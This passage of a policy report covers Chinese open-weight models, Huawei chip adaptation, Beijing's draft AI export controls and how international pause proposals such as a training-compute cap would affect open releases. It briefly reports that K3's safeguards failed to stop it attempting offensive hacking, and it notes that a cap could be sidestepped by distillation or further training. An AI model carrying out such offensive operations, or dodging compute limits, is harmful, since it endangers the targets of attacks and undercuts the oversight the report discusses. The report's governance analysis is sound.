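Luong also credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising large mixture-of-experts designs in open frontier models, though DeepSeek did not invent the technique. Developers choose such designs to save memory or computation, and can combine ideas from several countries. Copying a design does not tie a developer to a Chinese supplier. Mistral Large 3, for example, uses MLA, but Mistral AI trained it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's engineers helped make it run efficiently.

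### Tuning Chinese chips to open models

Chips may matter more, because the popularity of Chinese models could increase sales of Chinese hardware. A chip needs small programs, called kernels, for each operation a model performs. Most AI developers write kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a company that switches to another maker's chips must replace or rewrite them. CANN is Huawei's equivalent platform for its Ascend chips.

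When a company publishes a model's weights, any chipmaker can run the model, find its slow operations and write better kernels for them. It can also design its next chip for the model's number formats. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with an unusual number format, which the company said "is designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips" (quoted in Sharma). A month later DeepSeek launched V3.2-Exp with support for chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*.

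DeepSeek and Chinese chipmakers cooperated more closely on V4, released in April 2026. Eight Chinese chipmakers had the model running on the day of its release. According to TrendForce, this was the first time that Chinese chipmakers as a group had finished adapting, optimising and testing their systems for a model by its launch. Chips from companies other than Nvidia had usually been ready months later. Early access helped as well as open weights. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese companies early access to V4 while withholding it from American chipmakers. A developer could do the same with a closed model.

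Moonshot's K3 followed in July. Huawei announced support for it the day after the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署* (2026). For training, though, Huawei had adapted only the basic functions, on a version of the model with fewer layers. K3's weights use a compact number format called MXFP4, which Huawei's new Ascend 950 can process directly. Seven non-Chinese companies (AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm) published the format in 2023 through an industry group, the Open Compute Project.

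DeepSeek has since published much of the software that other Ascend users need. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, and on 1 December it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek reports that each response in a two-hour sample arrived at about 138 tokens per second, though caching meant the system did not have to process most of the input (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership between the two companies as a trade. Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs.

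Outsiders have found Huawei's chips harder to use. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of V4 Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's software, turn off several features that increase speed, and restart the system after recurring chip faults. Both versions eventually worked correctly. Yu used an older chip than the 950 and finished before DeepSeek released its tools, so the same job may now be easier. Chinese models may also help fill the gaps in Huawei's software. In *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), researchers ran DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models on Ascend chips and had them write kernels for those chips.

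Training a model is harder than running one. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4 models on a large Huawei system, where many operations were so short that the fixed overhead of starting each one reduced efficiency. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they access through partners abroad. Engineers at the Shanghai conference told them that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders.

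Shan and Patel predict that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. In the leaked transcript of his talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang said that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" CUDA's advantage. He also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that production capacity was still a constraint.

Even if they are right, open weights don't favour Chinese chips in particular. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers tuned V4 Flash for four accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, and generated more than 1,300 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests. SemiAnalysis reports that V4 Pro also ran well on Nvidia chips in its early days, and DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. Sharma points out that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather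 than years, "so no model is a standard yet".

The most likely result is therefore that Chinese companies will depend less on CUDA. For Huawei's platform to become a standard abroad, foreign customers would also have to buy or rent its chips. Huawei's cloud business began offering Ascend 950 computing overseas around the start of December, but it is too early to know how many customers it will attract.

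### American platforms and interfaces

Chinese developers distribute their models mainly through American websites. Moonshot published K3 on Hugging Face and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and DeepSeek put DeepInfer on GitHub too. China has built alternatives to most of the important American tools. Luong lists Gitee for sharing code, Alibaba's ModelScope for sharing models, and Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore for building them. PaddlePaddle and MindSpore compete with PyTorch, which Meta created.

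Huawei has nevertheless had to accommodate foreign developers' habits. Yu explains that Ascend users can work in PyTorch through an extension that translates its operations for Huawei's chips. Another extension connects the chips to vLLM, a popular program for running models, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. These extensions make Ascend easier to adopt, but Huawei must still follow the standard set by tools that originated in the United States.

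In September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. A complete ban on downloads might not be lawful, and foreign users could turn to ModelScope, so such an order might well speed up the move to Chinese platforms.

The interfaces between models and other software are also largely American. When Yu ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, other programs reached it through an "OpenAI-compatible" connection, which accepts requests in the format OpenAI devised for its own API. A company that already uses OpenAI can switch to such a model by changing little more than the address and the model's name. This helps Chinese models win customers, but those customers can leave just as easily.

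Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with other software. In 2024, the American company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a widely used method of connecting models to outside tools. China could still shape future interfaces, particularly if its models become the usual choice for agents.

### Licences

Chinese companies made their models popular by releasing them under licences that already existed. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 both come from American institutions, so releases under them have reinforced an existing standard.

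Some Chinese companies now write their own licences. Raschka's gallery shows that Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model under Apache 2.0 in August, then used its own licence for the full version in November. Moonshot, MiniMax and Baidu have custom licences for recent models, and Alibaba has one for an experimental Qwen model. Zhang and Xu criticise open-weight licences for departing from the spirit of open source. Because each company sets different conditions, these licences do not form a common Chinese standard that other countries could adopt. Nvidia, meanwhile, has released several models under OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models.

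### Safety tests and labels

China's regulators and laboratories are also working on how to test models. Luong notes that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released a framework for AI technical standards that emphasised the risks of open-source models. Luong expects China's domestic standards to matter more abroad as its models spread. This is possible but has not been shown, and a developer in Jakarta who downloads Qwen does not have to repeat the tests that Alibaba ran for Chinese regulators.

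Shared testing tools may spread more easily. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass covers hundreds of tests of language and multimodal models, and anyone comparing Chinese models has a reason to use it. Graylin and colleagues compare its role in China with that of American testing platforms such as HELM. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on international evaluation standards, and several people at the Shanghai conference favoured a global safety-testing standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. That global standard is still a proposal, and it would not necessarily promote Chinese rules, since other governments would have to agree to it.

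China has required online services to label AI-generated content since September 2025. The rule applies to companies that offer services in China, so it does not automatically cover someone who runs a Chinese model's weights elsewhere. A foreign government could copy the rule without using a Chinese model.

### From popular model to formal standard

Luong and Sharma both see standards as a major part of the contest, but neither names a case in which ISO or the ITU adopted a standard because a Chinese model was popular. They rely mainly on precedents from other technologies and on what could happen if adoption continues. Formal standards often take years to negotiate, and Chinese open models have been widely popular only since early 2025, so the lack of an example in their work is weak evidence that there won't be one.

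Patents give a reason to expect slow progress toward formal standards based on Chinese models, at least in the United States. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies do use Chinese models in their published work. Jin and colleagues suggest that legal review and concern about political scrutiny discourage companies from disclosing that they use these models. Companies that will not name a Chinese model in a patent may also be reluctant to support a formal standard based on one.

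Sharma considers adopters' dependence shallow for now, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to switch. The dependence could deepen if the ministry's adapted models, tools and trained engineers all came to rely on one Chinese model family. If a chipmaker outside China redesigned its products around a format DeepSeek invented, that would be stronger evidence of a Chinese standard than another billion downloads of Qwen.

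## How Beijing weighs openness against security and control

Beijing's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how much it values the spread of Chinese models than its officials' praise of open models as a benefit to poorer countries. Praise requires no sacrifice, and by 2026 the models had become strong enough to worry the government that promoted them. In July, news reports revealed that the Commerce Ministry had discussed restrictions with leading developers. The ministry proposed export controls on AI in October, but Chinese companies kept publishing weights throughout this period.

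### State plans and Xi's Shanghai speech

Chinese policy endorsed open source long before DeepSeek existed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the government's 2017 AI development plan, where it meant open-source development and sharing advances across industries. Officials now also use the phrase to refer to open weights.

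Later documents added a foreign-policy purpose. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for assistance to developing countries, and the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan included "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities". Cheung and Wang find the same aim in an eight-point action plan that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued in July 2026. Beijing could keep these broad promises of help even if the newest models were closed.

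Chinese rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster, a researcher at Stanford, says the government recognises the two can conflict but insists on having both.

In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping offered "four views" on international AI development. The first concerned openness and shared benefit, and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second concerned awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a CNAS article in The Wire China, adds that Xi described AI as "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. Xi ended the speech by appealing for better safeguards against "loss of control".

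Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by control. In *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But she doubts that it proves concern about AI systems pursuing goals of their own, because "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

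Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders are giving AI safety more emphasis. They used to mention it briefly or leave it until the end of their remarks, and Lu thinks they treated the risks of large models as distant while Chinese models lagged. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took the speech to mean that China was not ready to abandon open source, which offered a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". Xi did not state this aim, which is Schaefer's interpretation. Schaefer still expected stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish.

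### The May roundtable

Chinese scholars had begun to discuss such rules before Xi spoke. In May the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file information with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

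Cheung and Wang call this approach "tiered governance" and name several prominent legal scholars who support some version of it. Huang Li, whose research is state-funded, goes further and proposes a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would already have stopped some open releases, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which could find the flaws behind Washington's June order.

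Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes Chen's plan as an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The court's role did not make it government policy. By late July, however, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience.

Another speaker at the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University, worried that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Chinese officials have a broad idea of security that includes independence from foreign suppliers. A ministry using even a closed Chinese model would depend on the company that ran it, but with open weights the ministry could run the model offline with classified data.

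This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to hold weights, but it is a weaker explanation for publishing them worldwide, because a developer could give the files privately to Chinese ministries and banks. There must be other reasons for a public release, such as improvements from outside developers, work by chipmakers or influence abroad.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. The argument is only partly convincing, because attackers can rent computing power or use a hosted copy. A host may notice and block a customer planning a cyberattack, but a criminal who rents bare servers and installs the weights faces fewer checks.

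### The July meetings

On 7 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones, and the options went as far as barring public release. According to Gradient Flow, the discussions had been going on since June and also involved the state planning agency.

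The ministry considered simple licences for weaker models and much closer monitoring for stronger ones, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The ministry also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

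The proposals address two worries. Monitoring powerful models could limit cyberattacks, a concern that had become pressing after Anthropic's Mythos found long-standing flaws in widely used software. Penalties for distillation would protect Chinese companies' know-how, much as American companies want to protect theirs. Arcesati thought it was unclear which worry was the main reason for the discussion.

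Later in the month, regulators were reportedly also considering controls on chip technology and important training data, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says the measures could become part of the next revision of China's export catalogue, and that industry participants had reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

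None of this stopped Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3 the day before Xi's speech and uploaded the weights later that month, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called it surprising that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. State media celebrated the release. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua article carried by Guangming Online, said the new generation of models was poised to bridge the global "intelligence gap" by giving poorer countries affordable tools.

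Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped it by legal or other means. The inference is sound for K3, but it does not show that Beijing had settled on a policy. Officials may have preferred to finish general rules first rather than block a famous model during their own conference.

### The October draft catalogue

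China's official export catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

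The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but adding 23 AI technologies at once is a substantial change.

The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Exporting technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would only require a licence, perhaps because defenders use it too. Other AI entries cover the design of AI chips and the high-speed connections that let thousands of them work together. These have little to do with open weights, but they show that Beijing also wants to protect the hardware behind its models.

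The export rules for AI models depend partly on their training data, as the CCTV commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) explained on 22 October in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Companies could not export a model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive official category, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. They would also need a licence for AI agents above a certain level of performance, and could not export agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

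The draft also sets numerical thresholds, which Yuyuan Tantian says include more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 2 trillion weights and a capability among the world's top ten. Models with more than 2 trillion weights would face export restrictions, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news site Caixin. K3 and K3.1 Pro exceed that threshold, with 2.8 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is below it, with 1.6 trillion, though a model of that size could still be restricted because of its capability.

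Chinese developers can cross a size threshold more easily than a training-computation threshold, because their mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token of text. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but only about 104 billion are active for each token, so it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, not counting the extra computation for reinforcement learning. A traditional model of the same size, which would use all its weights for every token, would reach that total after about 6 trillion tokens.

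### New releases, published models and API access

The controls would not apply to an open-weight model that is already public, whose release regulators could not undo anyway. The controls exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means.

A new open release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the commerce ministry promises to grant it automatically. The ministry's answers to reporters, republished by the financial site JRJ as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe the process as close to "report and export". Companies would get similar treatment when they build their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, use foreign resources for joint research or help set international standards.

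Automatic approval is a mild requirement, but it gives the government a formal step between finishing a model and publishing it. Officials could later end automatic approval for some models without creating a new system. Automatic approval also seems to apply only to restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for permission to export restricted technologies but cannot export prohibited ones at all.

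| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights published before the rules | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
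| Restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Model trained on core data | Transfer abroad prohibited |

API access is outside the controls because the ministry defines an export as the movement of restricted technology from China to another country, and with an API the weights can stay in China. Running the model in a foreign data centre does move the weights, so the developer would need a licence, though an automatic one may be available if the developer controls the cloud.

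The distinction lets companies keep earning money abroad, as the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) points out. Beijing's approach also differs from the American order of June 2026, which blocked foreigners from using two models even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. But the access Beijing would restrict least also gives adopters the least independence.

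The draft is less strict about open releases than Chen's proposal in May. Chen wanted security assessments for strategic and frontier open-source technology, but the ministry offers automatic licences even for models above its thresholds. Companies seem to have influenced the details. Liu and a colleague said officials kept adjusting the AI entries to match developments in the industry, and that the final draft reflected many of the concerns companies had raised.

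The ministry offers China's diplomatic partners one explicit favour, promising "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Membership has so far added little to what countries can already download for free, but easier export licences could give them a practical reason to join if Beijing restricts its most advanced technology.

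### What happened after 16 October

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on the day the draft appeared. They must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. The last condition addresses cases like that of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up linked to Meta, which Chinese authorities were already investigating over its attempt to leave the country, according to FDD. The form asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These questions suit a contract between two companies better than an open release, where anyone may be the recipient and the price is zero.

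DeepSeek and MiniMax went through the process within a week. According to Yuyuan Tantian, both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies can continue commercialisation "as usual". The word "clear" in the title may suggest a stricter review than took place, since companies are asked to register but the announcement does not describe an official decision to approve or refuse. DeepSeek's models were already available abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

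Other releases continued. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights were public within a week of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot's K3.1 Pro followed in early November, although its size puts it above the proposed threshold. Registration did not halt publication, but these releases do not fully test the new rules, because the prohibitions and licence requirements had not yet taken effect.

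The public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the temporary registration requirement still applies. Zhipu's decision to hold back GLM 5.4's weights for safety work could reflect its own caution, a wish to sell API access first, or pressure from regulators. Nobody has published evidence that the government ordered it.

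### Three readings of Beijing's intentions

Webster reads Xi's speech as evidence of "an unresolved tension" between Beijing's support for open models and the equal weight it gives to security. Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when risks they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, which include goodwill, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on the high prices of their American competitors.

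In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, published in the New York Times, Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, wrote that the Chinese government had spent three years giving away its most capable AI and that this "generosity was always temporary". He thinks the July meetings gave the United States an opening, and that American companies should publish their own models on a dependable schedule so that developers who build on one can count on the next.

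The word "always" implies that Beijing planned to stop from the start, and a discussion of restrictions in 2026 cannot prove that. Describing the government as the giver is also too simple, because Moonshot and Zhipu published their models largely for commercial reasons, and ByteDance kept its best models closed under the same government. But Hsu's advice doesn't depend on Beijing's original intentions, because adopters would benefit from another dependable supplier even if China kept its models open for years.

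CNAS expects openness and security to become "increasingly difficult to reconcile". As Chinese models approach the frontier, open releases will spread powerful capabilities that Beijing cannot control afterwards. Regulators could set a limit for dangerous capabilities, but tests of those capabilities are unreliable. If regulators wrongly approve an open model, copies will spread worldwide before anyone discovers the mistake.

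In October, after the draft appeared, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the proposed controls "signaled a potential shift" in China's long-standing support for open weights, and considered what this would mean for countries seeking sovereign AI. "Potential" is accurate because the draft creates a way to restrict new releases but also instructs officials to approve them automatically.

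So far, events fit Webster's reading better than Hsu's. A government that had already decided to end open releases would have little reason to offer automatic licences or let state media praise K3. The CNAS argument that the tension is growing is compatible with Webster's view that it is unresolved. Hsu's view would become more persuasive if the ministry began to refuse licences for leading models without any new sign of danger. Refusals that came only after a serious incident would support Webster's.

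### What could tip the balance

Webster thinks political dissent is an unlikely reason for a clampdown. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience must use platforms with identity checks and surveillance, whichever model wrote the message. The strongest models also need expensive hardware, and their training already includes some political restrictions. Officials are probably confident they can manage this risk.

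Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible cause. A joint US and UK government analysis rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A stronger open model could help criminals or hostile governments attack Chinese systems. If attackers used one to cause a catastrophe elsewhere, China's reputation could also suffer. Webster compares the possible recriminations with those over Covid.

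A model's score on a hacking test does not, however, show how much its open release would endanger China. Mythos found software flaws when skilled security experts ran it with a frontier company's computing power. Webster asks whether any attacker has the skill, resources and motive to strike China and lacks only a better open model. The United States already has strong models, and China was vulnerable to American spying and sabotage before language models existed. The added danger therefore comes mainly from capable groups without access to the best closed models.

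Evidence that models could help people make biological or chemical weapons could also change officials' minds, even if researchers demonstrated the danger only in a laboratory. Officials could respond by banning the release of the most advanced models, but developers can also remove dangerous information from training data or train a model to refuse certain requests. China already regulates several stages of a model's development, so officials could order these measures and still allow open release.

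Beijing has so far had the advantage of following the Americans. Webster cites a common Silicon Valley estimate that leading open Chinese models are about six months behind the best US models. If a new ability proves dangerous, the Americans will probably discover it first, and Chinese officials will have time to stop a release or require safeguards. That warning time is shrinking. By October, K3.1 Pro scored above several of the best American models on Artificial Analysis' general index, although American companies have stronger unreleased models. If China took the lead in a dangerous field, its officials could no longer learn about the risks from another country's experience.

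If Chinese models caught up with American ones, releasing them openly would also give away more valuable technology. American rivals had little to gain from studying Chinese models while those models were weaker. The discussion in July of penalties for distillation suggests that officials now see some of the technology as worth protecting. This would be a reason to close models even if there had been no disaster and the models posed no danger.

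State media have also argued that openness can make AI safer. Yuyuan Tantian points out that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, while testing it for dangers requires far fewer resources, so open weights let many more researchers and governments look for problems. This is true, but testing before release would protect the public better.

### Moonshot's alternative to closure

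A company can reduce a model's dangerous abilities and still publish it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to make misuse harder. Constantin reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The score still rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, so the measure cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, because an attacker needs many of the same skills as an ordinary software engineer. Removing the most obvious material can't take those skills away without making the model worse at the work customers pay for.

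Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. The need for data, computing power and expertise would stop some criminals but probably not a well-funded state. Data removal may work better for biological weapons, where an attacker needs specialised facts that ordinary users rarely ask for, but Moonshot's result concerns only hacking.

The model went on sale a week after the draft catalogue appeared, so Moonshot almost certainly planned the removal earlier. There is no public evidence that regulators requested it. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure officials, avoid blame for an attack or make the model easier to sell to businesses. The Commerce Ministry could now ask other companies to make the same change before it considers a ban.

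### The price of openness

Beijing's choices suggest that it values open models for more than their contribution to Chinese capability. If capability were all that mattered, officials would have little reason to promise WAICO members easier access to technology or to give automatic licences to companies that help set international standards. Both provisions serve the influence that Chinese plans and scholars describe. But they are a small part of the draft, and openness also helps Chinese companies and chipmakers improve their products. The evidence shows that influence matters in Beijing's decisions, but not how much.

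So far the government has accepted that American companies can study Chinese models, that foreign hosts can earn money from them and that nobody can recall a release. It has also tolerated some risk of misuse, since K3's weights remained available despite weak safeguards. The proposed bans show that it is less willing to risk sensitive national data, agents built for defence and core government work, and specialised tools for attacking computer systems. It would also keep a close watch on chip technology, which China cannot easily replace if rivals gain an advantage.

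These sacrifices and risks have been fairly small because China's models were mostly behind. Publishing K3 did not require Beijing to give up a clear lead over the United States or accept a danger that American models had not already created. Whether Beijing would accept larger sacrifices or risks is untested. The Moonshot case suggests that the developer, at least, will accept a modest loss of hacking ability, and the draft suggests that Beijing will accept paperwork and some security risk before it stops open releases. Neither shows that Beijing would give up a large gain in capability for influence abroad, or keep publishing a model that had helped someone attack China.

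## What different kinds of pause would do to open releases

An international pause could stop Chinese companies from publishing models, depending on what governments agreed to forbid. The table shows how four pause designs would affect open-weight models from any country.

| Design | New frontier open models | New small open models | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Stop, after companies publish what they have already trained | Continue, possibly with inspectors' approval | Stay in use, but large modifications stop |
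| Slowdown of leading labs or automated AI research | Continue, perhaps later | Continue | Stay in use |
| Mandatory testing before release | Continue if they pass | Mostly continue | Stay in use |
| Release freeze | Stop | Depends on the threshold | Stay in use |

### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's researchers have drafted a 15-article treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence until it was safe to continue, potentially for decades.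 The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

Article IV of the draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and show the coalition's technical staff all the code and data. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

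The commentary on the same article describes the middle band differently, as "requiring reporting but not approval". The difference matters for open models because, under the article's own wording, American inspectors could veto a new small Qwen model and Chinese inspectors could veto a new Gemma.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose capping computation instead. A fixed cap would weaken over time, because better methods have each year cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The coalition would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban.

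The research ban covers publication. DeepSeek could release the weights of a permitted model, but not publish a paper on a banned method for training better ones. Training runs in the middle band could use only techniques on an approved list, so new open models would also stop introducing the kind of design changes that other developers have copied from DeepSeek.

### Which models would fit under the cap

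The rule of about six operations per active weight for each token gives the computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of active weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the cap and close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. The table shows the same calculation for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using the developers' published figures and leaving out any later training.

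| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion of 30 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Monitored |

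The cap would rule out Qwen3-8B, which runs on an ordinary laptop. A developer training on 36 trillion tokens of text could build a model with at most about 4.6 billion active weights. Training even the smallest Qwen3 model took 13 times the computation that a developer could use without reporting it.

Developers could fit larger models under the cap by training them on less text. A 27-billion-weight model would fit if trained on about 6 trillion tokens, a sixth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3, though it would probably perform worse than one trained on the full amount. Mixture-of-experts designs would also help, because only active weights count toward the cap. But a model with as many active weights as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would reach the cap after 1.6 trillion tokens, about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's training text.

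Chinese developers could therefore keep releasing new open models in the sizes that people download most, but they could not release new models of similar ability to the large ones that hosting companies rent out and that made Moonshot famous.

The permitted models would still be quite useful. If training methods kept improving at the historical rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, the date of the draft's estimates, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The coalition could lower the cap to compensate. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the less effective their plan becomes, because of this progress.

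Distillation could also make small models more capable. The draft's cap applies to the computation that adjusts a model's weights, which would not include the computation a larger model uses to write training text. A lab could therefore train a small model on answers from K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, and stay under the cap. The coalition could block this by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques.

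### Existing weights under the cap

None of the draft's 15 articles specifically covers the publication of weights. A cap makes such a rule less necessary for future models, since nobody could train one above it. But it doesn't cover models that companies trained before the agreement and never published. Alibaba, for example, could release the weights of Qwen 3 Max after the cap took effect. The coalition might object under Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Long negotiations would also give companies time to finish large training runs before the deadline.

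In a separate list of steps governments could take now, Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington and Beijing develop standards for open weights and for testing whether models could help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the commentary, nobody can stop people from using those with public weights, but it is feasible to stop large modifications. The draft classes all further training of an older model as "post-training" and prohibits any such run above 10²³ FLOP.

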